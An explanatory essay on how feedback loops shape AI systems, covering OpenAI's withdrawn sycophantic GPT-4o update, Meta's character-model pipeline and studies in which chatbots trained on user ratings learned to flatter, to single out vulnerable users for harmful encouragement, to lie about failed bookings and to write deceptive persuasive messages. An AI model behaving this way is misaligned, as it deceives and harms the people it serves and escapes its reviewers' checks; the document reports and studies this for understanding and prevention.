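Text has an advantage over weights because people can read it and delete it. Shao and colleagues traced their customer service agent's collapse to a particular refund by reading its logs. Deleting a memory also removes its influence on later answers. When the models in the 40 test cases had no histories to read, they made none of the unsafe choices.

Reading everything before it takes effect is much harder. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and saves one lesson from each, as the banking agent did. At 30 seconds a lesson, a reviewer would need more than eight hours a day just to read them, without checking whether they were true. After a year the agent would have saved 365,000 lessons, some of which would contradict each other.

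A careful reviewer could also miss the problem. A note such as "The customer asked for a refund, I gave one, and the customer rated me five stars" may be accurate, but it becomes harmful when the agent concludes that refunds are a good way to earn stars. Shao and colleagues recommend that a person review any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety constraints, but a note like this doesn't look like such an attempt.

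Deleting a false lesson gets harder when software reorganises the memory. If Spark combines five lessons into a general rule and someone later deletes a false one, the rule may still contain the error. A company would need a record of which lessons went into which rules. Deleting the refund note also wouldn't recover money the agent had already paid out.

Omissions that a reviewer can't see may also matter. Tablan and colleagues cite Zahn and Chana's finding that compressing an agent's context to save space removed 60% of facts and, without any warning, some limits on the agent's behaviour. If a summary leaves out "never issue a refund above £500 without approval", every remaining sentence can still be true, so the reviewer would have to compare the new text with the old to notice the omission.

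Companies can reduce the amount of review by reading only the lessons that agents retrieve most often and any that concern money, permissions or safety. Replit already does something similar by grouping failures so that engineers don't have to read every session. This approach works best for common problems, because a rarely used lesson, such as one about an unusual medical emergency, could go unread for months before an agent retrieves it.

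## What happens when people review each release of a chatbot?

A chatbot that gets a new version every month or two is much easier to review than an agent that saves a lesson after every conversation, which makes far too many changes for anyone to read. A team can spend days on one new version of the chatbot. OpenAI and Meta have both described pipelines in which users' reactions influence training but staff choose what to release. Even so, in April 2025, OpenAI's staff reviewed and released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

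### A reward for thumbs-up

The update was to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update combined many small changes that engineers had often tested separately.

The reward in OpenAI's training combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of responses that ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Engineers kept relying on these choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could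 make the model unsafe.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

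Suppose an honest answer scores 0.30 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.50 lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer still wins by 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Now suppose two other changes in the same update each happen to shift the total by 0.03 toward the flattering answer. The honest answer would stay ahead with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.01 and training starts to make flattery more common.

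OpenAI's early assessment was that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but may have made the model more flattering when combined. Its engineers had chosen the signals and their weights, but none of them is reported to have wanted a flattering model.

### The testers' warning

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update. OpenAI picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tried them on some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

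The other checks had gaps. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Offline tests of the model's behaviour generally had good results, but none of the tests before release tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

Staff also spent time talking to each new model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Employees who spoke to the Times remember a clearer warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If their account is right, whoever approved the launch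 overruled staff who had identified the specific problem. Neither OpenAI nor the Times names that person.

OpenAI launched a model that had good scores, despite testers' doubts, because the users who tried it had responded well. A week later, it described the decision as "the wrong call."

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained. To make fun of the new version, somebody pitched it a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

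The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But GG was also better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. It also couldn't easily remove only the flattery, because GG's changes were all in one set of weights.

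### Why the A/B test prevailed

Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that AI researchers are deeply inclined to trust measurements over gut feelings. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and the testers' unease was one of the few bad signs. Models that seem a bit odd are also common, so a company that stopped for every doubt would rarely release anything.

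OpenAI's A/B test, like Cursor's, measured nearly the same thing as the reward. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the product. A flattering model would probably do well on all of these, so the good result was poor evidence that the testers were wrong.

Suppose one update in ten is too flattering, and that 90% of flattering updates and 80% of good ones do well in A/B tests. A good A/B result then raises the chance that an update is too flattering only from 10% to about 11%. If testers object to 70% of flattering updates and 20% of good ones, an objection to an update that did well in the A/B test raises that chance to about 30%. That would justify a few more days of testing before sending the update to ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

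I made up these percentages. A company could estimate real ones by recording its testers' objections and checking later which were right. It would then know how much weight to give a tester's bad feeling about a release.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced its first fixes within days, including adjustments to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Its longer account on 2 May added changes to the release process. The company said it would:

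- explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the A/B results looked good
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- add tests for sycophancy, and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

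The first promise most affects who decides whether to launch. Before April 2025, a failed safety test could stop a launch, but testers' doubts were only advice. Under the new rule, doubts about behaviour could stop one too, although OpenAI didn't give the testers a veto or say who would decide. It also didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

GG remained ChatGPT's default after the rollback. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Reviewers who know about such a target may find it harder to reject a version that users like.

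By September 2026, OpenAI had moved one check much earlier. In a safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model, it described an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what people want and can block the model before the company's own staff use it.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff reported in the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about asking the user's permission before going ahead with tasks (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

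This is good evidence that bad behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, even when the model is more capable, but weaker evidence that the company would act on testers' impressions alone. Researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but they also had its poor alignment test scores to support them. GPT-4o's testers had no such scores. A harder test of the 2025 promise would be a model that scored well on everything but still seemed wrong to the people who talked to it.

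### How Meta uses annotators

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, all based on Meta's Llama 3.1. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. The other eight followed every three to six weeks until March 2025.

Meta aimed to increase engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engage at all. Gains in both are relative. If people used the characters on 10% of days, for example, an 8.8% gain in breadth would raise that to 10.88%.

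The training data for each version came from conversations with the previous one. Software removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks, thinned out near-duplicates and applied quotas, such as a cap of 3% on the share of conversations from any one character. Without that cap, fans of a few popular characters could have shaped how all the others talk.

Trained annotators then compared pairs of responses and picked the more engaging one. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote some poor responses. Meta discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so the model wouldn't learn that longer answers are better.

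These choices trained a reward model, which gives every response a score. If two responses score a and b, the reward model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as well as possible, and the chat model then learns to write responses with high scores.

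Meta's users supplied the conversations, while annotators supplied most of the judgments. This division may reduce sycophancy. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Many of Meta's annotators rated other people's conversations, and flattery is less persuasive when aimed at somebody else. In a second format, however, annotators had their own chats with the characters.

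The annotators' judgments were noisy and went out of date. A reward model trained on pairs where three annotators agreed predicted their choice 71% of the time. With a single annotator's choice, it was right 59% of the time, no better than before training. Another reward model, trained on data up to November 2024, predicted only 55% of the choices annotators made in December's live chats, barely better than chance. Adding the December data raised this to 67%. Meta had to keep collecting people's preferences because a model trained on earlier ones didn't predict choices in new conversations well.

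### Signals that Meta didn't trust

Meta also tried predicting five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only the predictions of continuing the conversation and of a thumbs-up, and gave them a small role. When the model wrote several responses to the same prompt, Meta used these predictions to help rank them, and the best responses became training examples. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning, but Meta didn't use its predictions that way.

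Nie and colleagues give four reasons for keeping them out:

- People often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over useful questions.
- They often give it at the end of a chat, when characters tend to say flattering things such as "thank you". The researchers link this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, get a different mix of positive and negative reactions from others, such as making images. A reward model can use this as a shortcut and score the activity instead of the answer.
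- The models that predict reactions pay too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

Choosing rewards carefully doesn't remove every unwanted habit. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so it couldn't reward them. The chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

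### Seven days with real users

Meta's team compared candidate versions on standard benchmarks, on its own measures of problems such as preachiness, and on how often the reward model scored their answers higher than the previous version's. Each version also had to pass automatic safety tests and a review by red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically giving the new version to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who kept the old one.

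The table shows the results for the eight versions after the launch. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the new version, first for prompts from the public and then for those from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
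| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, according to figures from Nie and colleagues. They say seven did, but seven is the number that improved each measure separately, and V8 lost a little breadth. In four of the six, both gains were too large to be easily explained by chance.

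Some of the improvement came from a feature that people designed and approved in the ordinary way, rather than from learning from conversations. V9 introduced image generation, which Meta credits with a 1.7% gain in breadth, practically all of V9's improvement.

Fresh conversations helped in a separate A/B test, where a model trained on prompts from the latest version's users gained 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth over one trained on older prompts. A slow review therefore has a drawback even when releases are weeks apart, though a much smaller one than at Cursor.

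### The version that scored too well

V12 looked better than any earlier version on the public's prompts, where the reward model scored it higher 70.7% of the time. On internal prompts it won only 43.7% of the time, and users in the A/B test engaged less deeply with it. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted, meaning it had learned to get high scores from the reward model in ways that didn't improve real conversations.

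Meta calculates these win rates before deployment, so the team could probably have seen the gap before any users got V12. This warning was a number, unlike the one at OpenAI, but the team did not yet have a rule for treating a very high score as a bad sign.

The team then set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. A large gap between win rates on the public's prompts and on internal prompts should count as a warning. According to Nie and colleagues, V13, V14 and V15 all followed this rule. But V14's win rate on the public's prompts was 68.1%, and it went on to produce the largest gain in breadth of any version. Perhaps someone made a sensible exception because V14 also did well on internal prompts. Or perhaps nobody enforced the limit. The limit may also have been looser than described, since the paper elsewhere mentions one of 70%.

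### Where the two pipelines differ

| Decision | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Staff chose and weighted the rewards, including users' thumbs | Staff chose engagement, and annotators supplied most of the reward |
| Limits | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it | Filters and quotas restricted the data, and users' reactions only helped select examples |
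| Release | Staff approved the model despite testers' doubts | Models had to pass a safety review, but the paper doesn't say who made the final choice |
| Stop | Staff restored the previous version within days | Staff corrected faults in later versions, and the paper describes no rollback |

Meta was more careful about training on users' ratings. But its annotators mostly judged which of two responses was more engaging, which is close to what the A/B test measured. Hundreds of people can take part in a pipeline like this without any of them asking whether the new version should be released. The red teamers came closest to asking this, since they could reject a version on safety grounds however engaging it was.

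OpenAI had people who asked that broader question, and some of them noticed the problem, but they had too little power over the answer. People reviewed each release in both pipelines, but favourable numbers from users carried great weight.

### How to tell judgment from ratification

Reviewers exercise real judgment if they would sometimes reject a version that scores well. If they always follow the score, the loop behaves much like one with an automatic release rule, only slower. OpenAI's process in April 2025 was between these two cases, because the company discussed its testers' doubts but based its decision on the A/B result.

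A list of releases can't show which kind of approval a company has, because it leaves out the versions that reviewers rejected. A short record of approvals is also weak evidence. Reviewers who reject 45% of high-scoring versions would still approve five in a row about 5% of the time, so five straight approvals can't rule out that reviewers are quite strict. A company would need to publish how many candidates reached the final review, how each one scored, and which ones reviewers rejected.

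Cases where the scores and the reviewers disagree are the most useful. For each one, an outsider would want to know whether Meta followed the scores or the reviewers, and why. V14 could be an example of good judgment, but only if someone at Meta wrote down a reason for exceeding the limit before the A/B result came in. A reason written afterwards could just be an explanation of a lucky outcome.

Testers who see a favourable A/B result before giving their verdict may dismiss their own doubts. A company could ask them to record a verdict before seeing the result, then check how often they change it afterwards. It could also require the people who want to release the model to explain in writing, before launch, why any serious objection from the testers is wrong.

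A company could test its reviewers by training a version to flatter people, attaching excellent scores like HH's, and submitting it for approval alongside the real candidates. Someone would be ready to stop it before it reached users. If the reviewers approved it, the company would know that they were relying on the scores.

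## What can such loops teach a system that nobody asked for?

OpenAI's staff released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because a score had gone up. Scores can rise for reasons nobody intended. Suppose a news site judges its software by how accurately it predicts which articles people will click. The software can score better by learning more about the site's readers. It will also score better if they become easier to predict, perhaps because inflammatory stories drive moderate people away, or because those who stay come to want more of the same.

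*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named this effect. A distribution is the mix of data that a system meets, here the readers and their interests. The shift is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. Sometimes designers want this, as with a car's collision alarm that makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicted. The news site's designers wanted better predictions, but the system changed the site's readership instead.

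### How a training set-up can switch the effect on

Krueger and colleagues built some simple tests to see when learning software takes this route. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. Its penalty is the square of each error, so the best guess for each number is zero. But whenever the program guesses more than 0.5 for B, the next A is exactly zero.

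Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1, so that guessing zero gives an average penalty of 1 per number, or 2 in total. If the program always guesses just over 0.5 for B, its average penalty for B rises to about 1.25, but its penalty for A falls to zero. The total drops from 2 to about 1.25, so the program scores better by making A predictable than by guessing both numbers as accurately as it can.

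Ordinary training almost never led the program to do this. It adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, and guessing zero for B always gives the lowest error. The benefit of guessing high comes one step later, so training doesn't count it.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many copies of the program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters the copies' settings. A copy that happens to guess high for B gets an easier task, scores well and gets copied. With large populations, the programs often ended up guessing high, even though the goal was still to minimise error and only the training set-up had changed.

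A method called context swapping counters this effect by repeatedly moving each copy of the program between separate copies of the task. If a program makes one copy of the task predictable, a different program gets the benefit after the swap. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without the outer loop.

Context swapping didn't work in their more realistic test, a simulated news site. The researchers had built the site so that people became more interested in the kinds of articles they saw, and came back less often if they disliked the top article. Some drift was therefore certain. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

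Companies can create an outer loop like this without meaning to. Suppose a team gives four versions of a recommender to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the best figures. Each version may have trained only on the next click, but the team's choice rewards any effect on users that improved the figures over the month. If one version did well because it drove away the people it served badly, the team will probably keep it.

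### Learning whom to flatter

A chatbot can also influence the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training used ratings of the latest version.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

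| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To say the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

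The model almost always behaved well at first, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic because many people in therapy would rate a hard truth more highly. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. A few were gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. The rest were independent and preferred sound advice. The conversations contained clues about which kind of user was speaking.

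Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else good advice. This earns the most thumbs-up because each group gets the answer it rewards. The researchers had not told the chatbot to treat anyone differently.

### Why the average looks fine

Suppose a chatbot starts using harmful flattery on the 2% of users who respond to it. Their approval rises from 20% to 95%, and nothing changes for other users.

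| Group | Share of users | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 2% | 20% | 95% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| All users | 100% | 69.0% | 70.5% |

Average approval rises by 2% × 75 = 1.5 percentage points. An A/B test with 100,000 ratings for each version has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the test will show a clear gain. A real improvement that raised approval by 1.5 points across all users would give the same result.

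Breaking the results down by country or age won't help if vulnerable people are spread evenly, because each group will show the same small rise. The team would have to look separately at people who are dependent on the chatbot, and its data probably has no such category. Reading conversations is also unreliable, because a reviewer who reads 50 chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user.

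Standard tests missed the problem for a similar reason. When 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the chatbot Williams and colleagues trained scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Few of the test questions would have contained the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

### Two remedies with mixed results

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have believed the remedy had worked.

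The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that training couldn't reinforce that behavior. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to put people off the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter missed this more often than the lies, and users would also find it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

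The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

The simulated users followed their prompts. In the advice setting, for example, users who took the harmful action went on to have a good experience and gave higher ratings, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They didn't test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

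The researchers' main defence is that the result doesn't depend on how most people behave. If a few real users reward harmful answers and the chatbot can recognise those users, training can teach it to give them such answers. This is a good argument, but 2% of users in therapy conversations is a much larger share than 2% of all conversations. If one conversation in 20 resembled therapy, vulnerable users would account for only one in 1,000 conversations overall. The researchers saw little sign that the effect faded at shares below 2%, but they didn't mix therapy conversations with the millions of unrelated requests, such as those about recipes and spreadsheets, that a real chatbot handles.

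Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, a 2024 user study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers. Those people were outside evaluators, and a model usually knows nothing about the individual evaluator who will judge it. Users reveal a great deal about themselves during a conversation, so they should be easier to manipulate individually.

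### When the chatbot can't tell who wants flattery

In the most recent test, reported in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the clues are missing. They used a published method for training empathetic chatbots, which rewards a model according to how its simulated users feel. In the method's standard set of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from zero to 50%.

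They then showed the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's members had judged half of the posters at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of those at fault. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by three or four points.

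The model also sided more often with people who were in the right. It could still judge who was at fault, but it had in effect lowered its standard for agreeing with anyone, because it couldn't distinguish users who would reward agreement from those who wouldn't.

Some posts ended with a request to be told directly if the poster was in the wrong, but this barely helped. In the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the model sided with at-fault posters about 11 points more often than before training if they made this request, and 13 points more often if they didn't. Training on the validation-seekers' preferences therefore also affected the answers given to people who wanted the truth.

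When the researchers gave the model each user's goal during training, it again singled out users who wanted validation. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with most other people. Hiding users' traits therefore spreads the harm more thinly than revealing them does, but neither approach made the model's verdicts fairer than they were before training.

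These users were simulated as well, and the controlled experiments mainly used one small model. But the researchers also tested six empathetic chatbots that other groups had released. Compared with the models they were built from, five of them more often sided with at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. Kardia-R1 did so 64% of the time, up from 30% for the original model. The released chatbots differ from the originals in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the only cause.

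Products with memory give a model many more clues about its users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) put a one-paragraph description of the user before a question and measured how often models agreed when they should have objected. Such agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. The researchers didn't train these models on the profiles, so the experiment shows how the models responded to such clues before any loop had rewarded them for it.

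### Winning customers, voters and followers

Companies also want models that win over people who never asked for advice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages from facts about a real product, candidate or news event. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between the messages, and the model trained on the majority's choice. The table below uses a version of the method in which the model also learned to predict what the simulated audience thought of each message.

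The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't compare them with the facts. Another model, GPT-4o, did that afterwards.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
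| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Both models got better at winning, though Qwen barely improved at sales. Deception rose in five of the six cases. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Campaign statements also became more populist, and one began to describe the "radical progressive left" as attacking the constitution.

Some of the falsehoods were small. A pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the article said at least 78. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the audience's choices didn't reward them for it. The same gap in the feedback allowed the booking chatbot to lie, and it could let Cursor's coding model earn rewards for code with hidden security flaws.

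The paper's headline comparison for sales pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, deception rose by only 5.7%. The Llama model's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition for an audience doesn't always reward lying. A developer would have to measure deception in each task to find out whether it does.

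El and Zou also checked one result with real people. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The persuasive gains can therefore carry over from simulated customers to human ones, though the test doesn't show that people chose those descriptions because they were deceptive.

### How training amplifies agreement

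A model doesn't need to invent flattery for training to increase it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on the scores of a reward model, as Meta did. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of each answer is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

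Here β is the strength of the training, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. If β is 2, training multiplies the weight of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. Agreement then has a weight of 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 against 0.70 for correction, so the model agrees 54% of the time. If corrections had scored 0.5 higher instead, agreement would have fallen to about 14%.

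The direction of the change therefore depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the model became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Preference training can thus make a model more honest on most questions while making it flatter people on a large minority.

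The bias has to come from the people whose choices trained the reward model. Like John Schulman, Shapira and colleagues suspect that it is worst when people rate answers to their own questions. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. Thumbs ratings in a chatbot always come from the person who asked the question, unlike many of the annotators' judgments that Nie and colleagues used at Meta.

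Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide indirect evidence from three collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the gap was 8.6 percentage points overall, but 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim. In Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. The collections differ in too many ways to show that rating one's own conversation caused this difference.

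Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would exactly cancel the advantage and keep agreement at 30%. They prove that, under their assumptions, the right penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing while changing the result of training as little as possible. They haven't tested the penalty in a full training run. Applying it also requires software that can detect when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them, and a model might learn to avoid detection by agreeing implicitly.

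Replacing human raters with an AI judge can bring back the same bias toward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Models trained on 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, a developer who asks for a supportive assistant could unintentionally get a more flattering one.

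### Was the flattery there already?

Two papers from autumn 2026 question how much preference training is to blame. Most chatbots go through at least three stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from huge collections of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes after both.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a checkpoint from every stage. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores, in per cent, before and after preference training.

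| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters users who ask for personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In all nine, the model already had at least 92% of its later score by the end of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. The researchers measured how strongly each dataset activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from fine-tuning.

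Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two forms of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. After pre-training alone, models already deferred to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But they mostly kept their correct answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". After fine-tuning or later training, they gave up far more of them, including many that they had held firmly.

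Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models often gave way to objections after pre-training alone. Their simulated users made increasingly elaborate arguments, while Yao and colleagues' users offered no reasons, so the two results may be compatible. Both teams found that models had the habit of giving way by the end of fine-tuning. In Yao and colleagues' tests, preference training then strengthened the habit in one family of models and weakened it in another.

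A company therefore can't assume that ignoring users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will give it an honest chatbot. These results also weaken the excuse that a model flatters people only because they asked for it. As Yang and colleagues point out, developers rather than users pick the examples for fine-tuning, so developers are more responsible for flattery that begins there.

The results don't rule out preference training in general as a cause of flattery. Other AI models that had already had preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so some of the flattery may have come from those models' users or annotators. The models with published stages were all small, and their developers had used fixed collections of preferences, while a feedback loop keeps collecting new reactions to the model's latest behaviour. OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o episode also points to the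 reward it had added for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

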